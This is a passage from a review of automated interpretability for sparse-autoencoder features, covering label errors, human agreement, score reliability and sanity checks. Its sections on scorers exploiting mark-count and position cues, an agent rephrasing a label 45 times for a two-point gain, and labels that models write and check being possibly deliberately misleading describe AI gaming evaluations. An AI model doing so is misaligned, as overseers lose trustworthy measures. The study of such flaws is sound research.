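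The test passages in this study were probably more balanced. Jin and colleagues don't report the share of "no" answers, but they print one set of 15 passages for a feature labelled as round or circular shapes. Five clearly mention such a shape, and a sixth uses "round" in another sense. If a third of all answers in the study were "yes", chance agreement would be about 56%, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of about 0.94, which is excellent. If only one answer in twenty were "yes", kappa would be about 0.72. Jin and colleagues could have resolved this uncertainty by publishing kappa with the match rate.

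Jin and colleagues also compared human and GPT-5-mini scores for each feature, where the score is the share of the 15 predictions that were correct. The correlation averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators. This is compatible with the 97.3% because, although each annotator differed from the model on only 10 to 15 answers, one answer changes a feature's score by almost seven percentage points. If most features score about the same, a dozen changes are enough to change their ranking. The 0.74 is therefore more informative for somebody who wants to know which features have good labels.

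The people and the model probably also made many of the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time for the two kinds of SAE that supplied the 30 features. If those features were typical, the model was wrong on about 8% of the passages. Since people disagreed with it on less than 3%, both would have been wrong on at least 5%. They had seen the same examples and drawn similar conclusions from them, much like human raters who agree because the same display misled them.

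Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, ran a blind test that also compared two people with each other. Their units are the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, rather than SAE features. Experts are parallel sub-networks of a layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A label describes the tokens that reach one expert, such as words for physical injuries or the names of electronic components.

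The test covered 150 passages for 25 experts of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each passage, two people and the scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, independently judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Person and model | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The model agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Chance agreement was about 63% in both comparisons. The result supports using the model in place of one more human rater. However, agreement between two people was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5, so matching it does not make the model a very consistent rater.

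The people and the model in this test applied the same labels, so it measures whether the model interprets a label as people do, not whether the label is correct. Lasy and colleagues measured correctness separately by comparing the scorer's answers with the router's actual choices. With the same model as scorer, the labels averaged 0.49 on F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Answering "yes" to everything would have given 0.26. The labels were thus useful but far from complete, as judged by a scorer that interprets them much as people do.

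### What automation saves

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200. That may be somewhat low, because at their own prices for scoring, processing 40 passages per feature would cost over $400, but only the order of magnitude matters here. A person spending half a minute on each feature would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

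Testing the labels costs far more than writing them. With 100 test passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, fuzzing a million labels would cost about $6,800 and detection about $5,900. Simulation would cost $36,000 in its cheapest form, in which the scorer predicts all the activations in a passage at once, and over $2 million if done token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These prices are from 2024, but their ratios are why many researchers have moved from simulation to detection and fuzzing. Choi and colleagues, who wrote and tested many labels for each neuron, spent about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all of Llama 3.1 8B.

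At these prices, researchers can label every unit of a model instead of a sample, search the labels for a topic, and repeat the labelling whenever they train a new SAE. Every label also comes with a score, which hand-labelled features rarely have. The evidence that these scores match human judgement comes from much smaller samples. Paulo and colleagues' comparison covered 81 features, Jin and colleagues' covered 30 features, and Lasy and colleagues' covered 25 experts.

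## What do automated labels get wrong?

Detection and fuzzing scores show how often a label leads to wrong predictions, but not what is wrong with the label. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for the causes by checking 50 labels by hand. The labels described the first 50 of about 16,000 features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had written them using Delphi, the software that implements Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.

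A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Main problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, although the feature's role is to affect the next token | 7 |
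| False | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The 38% is a rough figure. It comes from 50 features, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%, and Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the labels against requirements they had set themselves. The standard is also strict, since a true label can fail for being too long. But other researchers have found the same kinds of error in much larger samples.

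### Too broad or too narrow

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the much broader label "belt". New sentences that a language model wrote from this label did not reliably activate the feature. The label looked fine in ordinary text because the passages that activated the feature contained the word "belt".

A scorer can easily miss this error if it sees only activating passages and random ones, since few random passages mention belts. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the invented feature 4112, labelled "cancelled events", one such sentence might be "the two errors cancelled out".

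One Delphi label, "The phrase 'so far'", was too narrow. People who investigated the feature found that it also responds to "thus far" and "to date".

A label can be too broad and too narrow at once. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on only 64% of these sentences. The researchers also searched a large text collection for words that activated the neuron, and only 50% of those words fitted the label. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

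The paper explains how such labels can score so well. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can lower the score only if a random text mentions 2001. If a share q of all texts do, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

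If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the probability is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Even an accurate label may be too broad to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 labelled features from two models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. A detection score cannot reveal this problem, because the label may predict each of those features well. McCann proposes a stricter test, in which a scorer must use the label to distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates a similar one. People wrote all 722 labels, so this error is not unique to language models. It is probably less common than this sample suggests, because many of the features from one model concern the same few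 grammatical concepts.

### True only of the strongest activations

Some labels are too narrow because the explainer was given only the top-activating examples. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, obtained a label about buffers this way that did not cover the feature's weaker responses to "buff" and "Buffy". To measure the general effect, they tested labels on passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range. Labels written from top examples were better for ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker.

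Showing the explainer the whole range of activations does not fully solve the problem, because the label may then become too vague. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that top activations often suggest a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. So a short label often has to ignore most activations or describe them loosely. If the labeller stated which range the label covers, readers would at least know which choice was made.

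Labels also depend on the choice of text, as with the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the collection. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 rate news summaries. For each criterion, they found 42 to 87 features that were active more often on good summaries or on bad ones. Neuronpedia's labels for these features are about numbers and code, not quality. The labels may be accurate for general text, and features for numbers might well be active in this study because the researchers recorded activations just before the model gave a rating from 1 to 5. But somebody searching the labels for "summary quality" would not have found these features.

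### Silent about the output

Seven labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample did not mention their feature's effect on the output. One of these features predicts that the next token will relate to applications, but Delphi's label described only the preceding text.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such labels reveal about a feature's effects. The researchers amplified a feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two other features. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set produced with the labelled feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

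For SAE features taken from between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, labels written from activating text led to the right choice 49.2% of the time. Labels written from output evidence scored 56.5% when based on the tokens that a feature's direction promotes or suppresses, and 54.9% when based on the tokens whose scores changed most when the feature was amplified. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the advantage is real but modest. Labels from activating text generally did better on a test of which inputs activate a feature.

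The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. One feature is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Either fact alone would give a misleading label, but together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. For Gemma 2, combining the evidence improved results on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method.

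Output evidence can also help when there is no activating text to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's text collection, based on the words those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from between layers, but only 9% of those from inside the layers.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives a stronger reason not to infer a neuron's role from its label. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace the activations of chosen neurons with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. In most such tests, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numbers had somewhat more effect, but still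 far less than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem is treating single neurons as units of explanation.

### False or unusable

Delphi labelled one feature as responding to "short substrings", but it responds to tokens ending in "u". Spelling is hard for language models because they receive text as tokens instead of letters. Another feature was labelled as responding to the preposition "on", but it responds to nouns related to television. This error presumably occurred because the two often appear together. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a feature's top examples suggested verbs that take a body part as an argument, contrary to its automatic label.

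A label can also be true but useless to a reader. Delphi's label for one feature used 89 words to list days of the week and fragments of time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe the same feature as "temporal information in formal event announcements". A scorer can check a long list item by item, but a person comparing hundreds of labels needs each one to state the pattern.

Short labels can also be unclear. More than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contain the phrase "related to". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Someone who finds the label in a database can't ask which was meant. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free text with a structured language for labels. The resulting labels were as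 accurate as free-text ones, and shorter and more consistent.

### Bad labels or bad features?

When a label makes wrong predictions, rewriting it will help only if the feature has a pattern that a better label could describe. Puri and colleagues use four measures to find where the problem lies:

- **Clarity:** whether sentences written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
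- **Responsiveness:** whether natural passages that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more than passages that do not.
- **Purity:** whether the feature's strong activations are limited to that concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The "belt" label had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, which suggests that the feature has a consistent meaning but the label describes it imprecisely. Another label named a unit's main concept but had low purity because the unit also responded to unrelated things. A longer label might list everything the unit responds to, but the unit would still lack a single meaning.

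Low clarity can still have two causes. If new sentences about cancelled events fail to activate feature 4112, the label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some cancellations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these causes in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without using labels. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, have it write ten similar ones, and define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

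In an SAE with about a million features, also trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne incorrectly cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. However, the test excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, so it may have missed many of the worst cases.

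To check that the new passages were fair tests, people judged 62 that had failed to activate a feature alongside passages that had activated it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. The features had therefore failed to activate on text that a person would expect to activate them. Tian and colleagues also noticed in early trials that adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to the labels being too general.

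*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) traces some of these misses to the design of the SAE. It studies SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. Rare features often barely rank in the top k, so a paraphrase can push them out even though the meaning is unchanged. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the SAE reproduced the model's activations more accurately. A rare feature may sometimes respond to exact wording, in which case it should drop out. Otherwise, the remedy is a better SAE, because no label could usefully describe accidental gaps in a feature's activation.

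### An agent and human experts try to do better

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent to avoid the errors they had found. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, as Delphi's explainer did. But it could also look at weaker activations, see which words a feature promotes, amplify the feature, write its own test sentences and revise its label. When one feature seemed to respond to "video", the agent tried sentences about music videos and found that the feature actually responded to recorded evidence. The agent also corrected the label about the preposition "on".

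They then had experienced interpretability researchers label features using Neuronpedia, their own prompts and the same kind of amplification. Haiku 4.5 scored the labels for 27 features. The comparison used detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, which ranks passages by their similarity to the label, as measured by a separate model.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
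|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi, in one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent did no better than Delphi, although it cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and the experts had the best for one. The agent often forgot its earlier findings or replaced a correct label with a worse one. In one case it rephrased a label 45 times to gain two percentage points without investigating further. This failure may be specific to this agent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that their agents improved on one-shot labels for Gemma 2 models.

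The experts' low scores are harder to explain. The experts may simply have written worse labels. One of their labels, which said that a feature responds to grammatical words used in non-standard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that this label was accurate when tested by hand, but they had a stake in the comparison. The experts had also written their labels to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's requirements, so the claim that these labels were better is partly circular.

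The scorer may instead have penalised accurate detail. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", while the experts wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection and the experts' label scored 59%, although the experts' label covers the same phrase and adds only two rarer ones. Even if the additions were wrong, they should have caused few errors, since most passages contain neither phrase. The scorer probably misapplied the longer description.

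Two other results support this explanation. The experts did almost as well as the others on the embedding score, which does not require a language model to apply the label as a rule. This support is weak, because Paulo and colleagues found that embedding scores have a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings. The stronger evidence is that the human labels in their earlier comparison matched those of the best models on detection and fuzzing. People can therefore write labels that score well, and the difference here may come from the qualifications that the experts added.

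Some experts' labels also described something that the scorer did not measure. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the experts' label described its effect on the next token and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. Detection measures only whether a label predicts activation, so the lower score does not show that the experts' label is wrong.

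Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that label scores have a ceiling, because many SAE features may have no accurate one-sentence description. The best scores fell from 91.6% for features dominated by one token to 76.7% for features spread over many, but each group contained only five features. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached any such ceiling. The study covered 27 features and had no independent judges of label quality, so it cannot show how far the experts themselves were responsible for their lower scores. A blind comparison of the labels, or a test of whether text written from each label activates the feature, would be more informative.

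### What better models can and cannot fix

Puri and colleagues had several language models label the same kind of SAE feature. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Better models wrote more precise labels. Upgrading from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o raised clarity as much as the upgrade between the two Llama models did, but it raised responsiveness and purity much less and did not improve faithfulness. In a separate comparison, labels based only on the words a feature promotes raised faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because these labels did not describe what activates the feature.

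These explainers are all old. Current models probably make fewer mistakes about spelling, confuse fewer words that merely occur together, and follow length instructions more reliably. But even a more capable explainer cannot reliably describe a feature's weak activations, its behavior on other kinds of text, or its effects on the output if it sees only the feature's top examples from one collection. Separately, labels that models both write and check could be deliberately misleading.

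Giving the explainer better evidence may not be enough either. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could amplify a feature to see its effect on the output, but it rarely did, because describing that effect did not raise its detection or fuzzing score.

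## Do automatic scores measure the quality of a label?

Researchers use detection, fuzzing and simulation scores to pick the best of several labels, to find a model's most interpretable features, and to compare SAE designs. On the same scores, labels by Parkhamchuk and Payne's human experts did worse than automatic labels. All these uses assume that a score depends mainly on how well the label describes the feature. If so, the score should stay about the same on new examples, and a high score should be hard to get without reading the label. It is only partly right to also expect the score to drop sharply if the model had learned nothing.

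### Does the score repeat?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how far a feature's score moves when researchers change details of the test. It uses SAEs from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with between 100 and 267 features per experiment. The scores are simulation, detection, fuzzing and Puri and colleagues' purity. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

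- **Text collection:** the Pile, C4 (another collection of general web text), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **Random draw:** five separate draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most, with a new label and a new score each time.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash, a small Google model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original label and three paraphrases of it.

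Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To summarise each experiment, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score moves from one repetition to the next. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which researchers usually call good. If the two values are the other way round, the ICC is 0.25, which is poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

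| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The last row shows that paraphrasing a label barely changes its simulation and detection scores, so these scores depend on the label's meaning and not its exact words. Fuzzing scores are not stable even under paraphrase. The first row is the most damaging, because the draw is arbitrary and most papers make only one. The simulation value there is −0.02, which is an estimate of roughly zero because a true share cannot be negative. A feature's simulation score on one draw therefore did not help predict its score on the next.

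For feature 2208, all five draws produced almost the same label, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The passages used for the test must have caused the change, rather than new examples leading to new labels. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time.

The study also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, including the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the text attributes 59% of the variation to the draw and under 7% to the design, while the table gives 50% and 2%. With either set of figures, comparing two SAE designs using one draw each mostly measures the effect of the draw.

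An average score can hide changes in how features rank. If two features score 0.9 and 0.5 on one draw, and 0.5 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times. For detection on Pythia-160M, the average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws while the ranking changed almost completely. If two people each picked ten of the 239 features at random, their lists would share 0.4 features on average. The top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about that little, or less, for simulation, detection and purity. Anyone who uses these scores to pick the "most interpretable" features for closer study is therefore largely picking at random. With paraphrased labels, by contrast, about nine of the top ten detection features on Apertus-8B stayed the same.

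Some of this instability comes from the small size of the tests. Each detection score was based on ten activating and ten other passages, so one changed answer moved it by 0.05. The features' scores typically differed from their average by only about this amount. An ICC is bound to be low when the items differ by little more than a single answer, just as kappa is low when nearly all verdicts are the same. A longer test, or a sample with some clearly bad features, would give a higher ICC.

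The simulation result is odd in a different way, because the average over all 239 features swung from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. If each feature's examples had varied independently, that average would have moved by only about 0.02. Something common to all the features in a draw, such as a shared random seed, probably shifted them together. In the prompt printed in the paper, the scorer is also told to give one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as predicting every token. With so few numbers in each correlation, this version may be noisier than the one Bills and colleagues designed. The result is a good reason to repeat a simulation test, but the 59% figure can't be assumed to hold for other tests.

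A score can change with the text collection and still be reliable. If a feature responds to different things in news reports and in chat logs, a label written from the news should score worse on the chats. But differences in the kind of text do not explain every change. The Pile and C4 are both general web text, yet their top-ten simulation lists overlapped less than chance would predict.

### Can a scorer do well without the label?

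Repeating a test cannot reveal a flaw that affects every run. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws by writing simple rules based only on how the software built the test, such as which tokens it marked, without using the label or the words of a passage.

The main case is the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE from GPT-2 Small. Each test has twenty passages that activate the feature and five that do not, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. The other passages have no activations to go by, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens in each, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which are not marked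 in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages usually have more marks.

Feature 4112 can illustrate this with one passage of each kind, with the marks in bold:

- **Activating:** Noon ferry **cancelled** because of high winds
- **Not activating:** The **museum** opens at nine on **Sundays**

Suppose the activation is 9 on "cancelled" and 1 on "because". Only "cancelled" reaches 30% of the maximum, so the first passage gets one mark. But two of its tokens are active, and if that number is typical, every passage of the second kind gets two marks. A scorer who reads the label "cancelled events" will accept the first passage and reject the second, but so will a rule that ignores the label and rejects any passage with exactly two marks.

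Chen applied the counting rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen features. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of other passages rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

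The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks on the non-activating passages in advance. The software computes that number from activations that a scorer never sees. A second rule doesn't need that number. It accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the same test, and it scored 0.905. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, but then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The second rule still has the advantage of comparing all 25 passages, whereas the language models judge five at a time. On a much smaller set of 27 tests from Gemma 2, the difference between this rule and the language models was too uncertain to show which was better.

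Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not their marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. To check the reconstruction, Chen ran the original scoring software on 2,030 stored tests. The software's marks matched the reconstructed ones for every passage, and it reproduced the original order of the passages in each test.

The current version of the Delphi software has a different flaw. In passages that do not activate the feature, it always marks the token at one position, but it marks that position in only 4.3% of activating passages. A rule that checks whether this position is marked scores 0.978. Detection does not mark tokens, so it cannot leak information this way.

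In a simulation test, the position of a token or passage can reveal where the strong responses are. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the middle token in 91% of cases. Predicting a response only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73, well above many published simulation scores for real labels. In OpenAI's data from 2023, each neuron's five strongest passages come first in the file. Predicting a constant response throughout those five passages and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.23 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4 reached 0.16 with the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the file and could not have used this shortcut, so the comparison shows only that a score of 0.16 requires little skill.

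The existence of a shortcut does not prove that scorers take it. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. There is a formula for the best balanced accuracy that any rule can reach by reading marks alone:

best balanced accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

Here D measures how much the marks on the two kinds of passage differ, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns that never coincide. In the ferry and museum example, D is 1 and counting marks always gives the right answer. In the rebuilt tests, D is close to 0, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers behind the stored tests, changed by only 0.001, so the model had not been relying on the marks. Paulo and colleagues' random labels scored near chance on fuzzing, which also suggests that scorers use the labels.

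The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is more suspect because it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not run it on the rebuilt tests. Models trained specifically as scorers might learn such shortcuts more readily. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's stored passages, once with labels and once without. The version without labels scored 83% as high as the version with them.

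Chen concludes that one can tell little about a label from the level of its score on these tests, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. For 49 features, the ranking on the stored passages correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on new passages cut at random positions. Chen tested for damage to the rankings and found none, though the test may not be very sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue, the test found no damage in any of 200 trials, and the cue had hardly changed the ranking.

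On the new passages, a token's position no longer revealed anything about its activation. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real labels, and 0.013 when it used labels from other features. These are simulation scores, so they aren't comparable with the fuzzing accuracies above. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Automatic scoring can therefore measure something about labels, as long as the scorer can't do well on the test in some easier way.

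### Does the score depend on what the model has learned?

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising a classifier's weights, and the same test can be applied to SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and several versions with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

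In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise, so the model received a different input each time "small" appeared. Labels for this control scored near chance, which shows that the scores can fall when there is nothing to find.

The difference between the control and the other random models suggests that the high scores come from information that was already in the words. Random layers pass this information on, as with the probes on random versions of BERT, so the SAE can still find a direction for a particular word. In one randomised model, one feature responded to the word "small" in all its top examples, and another responded to "tasks". Such features are easy for an explainer to describe and for a scorer to predict. The label is then correct and its high score is justified,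 but the score is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two cases. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had many features that combined high entropy with a high label score, such as a feature that responds to many different words with a shared meaning. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds to a jumble also has a high value, but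 together with the label score it is informative.

Other evidence suggests that this result does not hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores clearly separated trained from random models with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. An earlier study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because meaningful words are rare in the input and an SAE is trained to find that kind of rarity, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

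Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the features stand for. The researchers trained three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
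- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training can adjust only the activation threshold and the directions.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection, using 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. The average score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the abstract gives 0.87). From these scores alone, a feature's direction seems to have little effect on whether people can interpret it.

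This comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a soft-frozen direction can still change a lot during training. It must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction at that limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given concept closely, but it can still get much closer than a random direction would.

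Second, a detection score tests when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so the fairest baseline for a label score is the version with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, so the detection score did reflect that the activation patterns were random. Still, somebody who inspected only the best-scoring features of the frozen encoder would find convincing ones, including one for words that express kindness.

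Korznikov and colleagues report similar results for two measures that need no label: how well a single feature predicts a property of the text, and how well editing the features changes one fact without disturbing others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on both. Among the restricted SAEs, the frozen decoder did best on prediction (0.69) but scored only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did best on editing (0.73) but scored 0.66 on prediction. Across all the models and SAE designs tested, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. The label scores come from a single run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is real.

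Korznikov and colleagues respond to the objection that SAE features work as groups, so each direction need not mean something alone. They answer that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, and that ordinary SAEs were only 3% to 8% better than the best baseline even when a prediction used five features together. They call their paper a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and their evidence supports that modest reading. A label can score highly whether the feature is well learned, is a slightly adjusted random one, or reflects a word that any network would pass on.

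### Controls, repetition and fair comparisons

The cheapest control is to shuffle the labels, so that the scorer judges each feature with a label written for another one. Any score that survives this cannot come from the label's content. Chen adds a second condition, which is that the real label should beat the best rule that ignores labels altogether:

score with real label > best label-free rule ≥ score with shuffled label

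On Neuronpedia's stored passages, Jev failed the condition because it averaged 0.48, while always guessing the middle token gives 0.73. Jev passed on the new passages, where no single position rule that Chen tried scored above 0.02. The condition can reveal a flawed test, but passing it doesn't prove that a test is sound, because there may be a higher-scoring rule that nobody has tried. It is better to also remove the cues by cutting passages at random positions and giving both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks.

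Against unstable scores, the obvious remedy is to average several draws. If the draws are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k draws:

reliability = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

With the detection ICC of 0.18, averaging five draws gives a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes 14. Using more passages in each test should help similarly, and Paulo and colleagues used 100 per feature instead of 20. Simulation's ICC is about zero, so no amount of averaging would give a dependable ranking, and researchers would first have to find out why the scores vary so much.

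*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes that researchers repeat part of their evaluation and trust the scores only if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The second threshold is too lenient. With 239 features, two top-ten lists would meet it by sharing 0.8 features on average, so nine of the ten could still differ. An overlap of at least half would be a better threshold for studying particular features.

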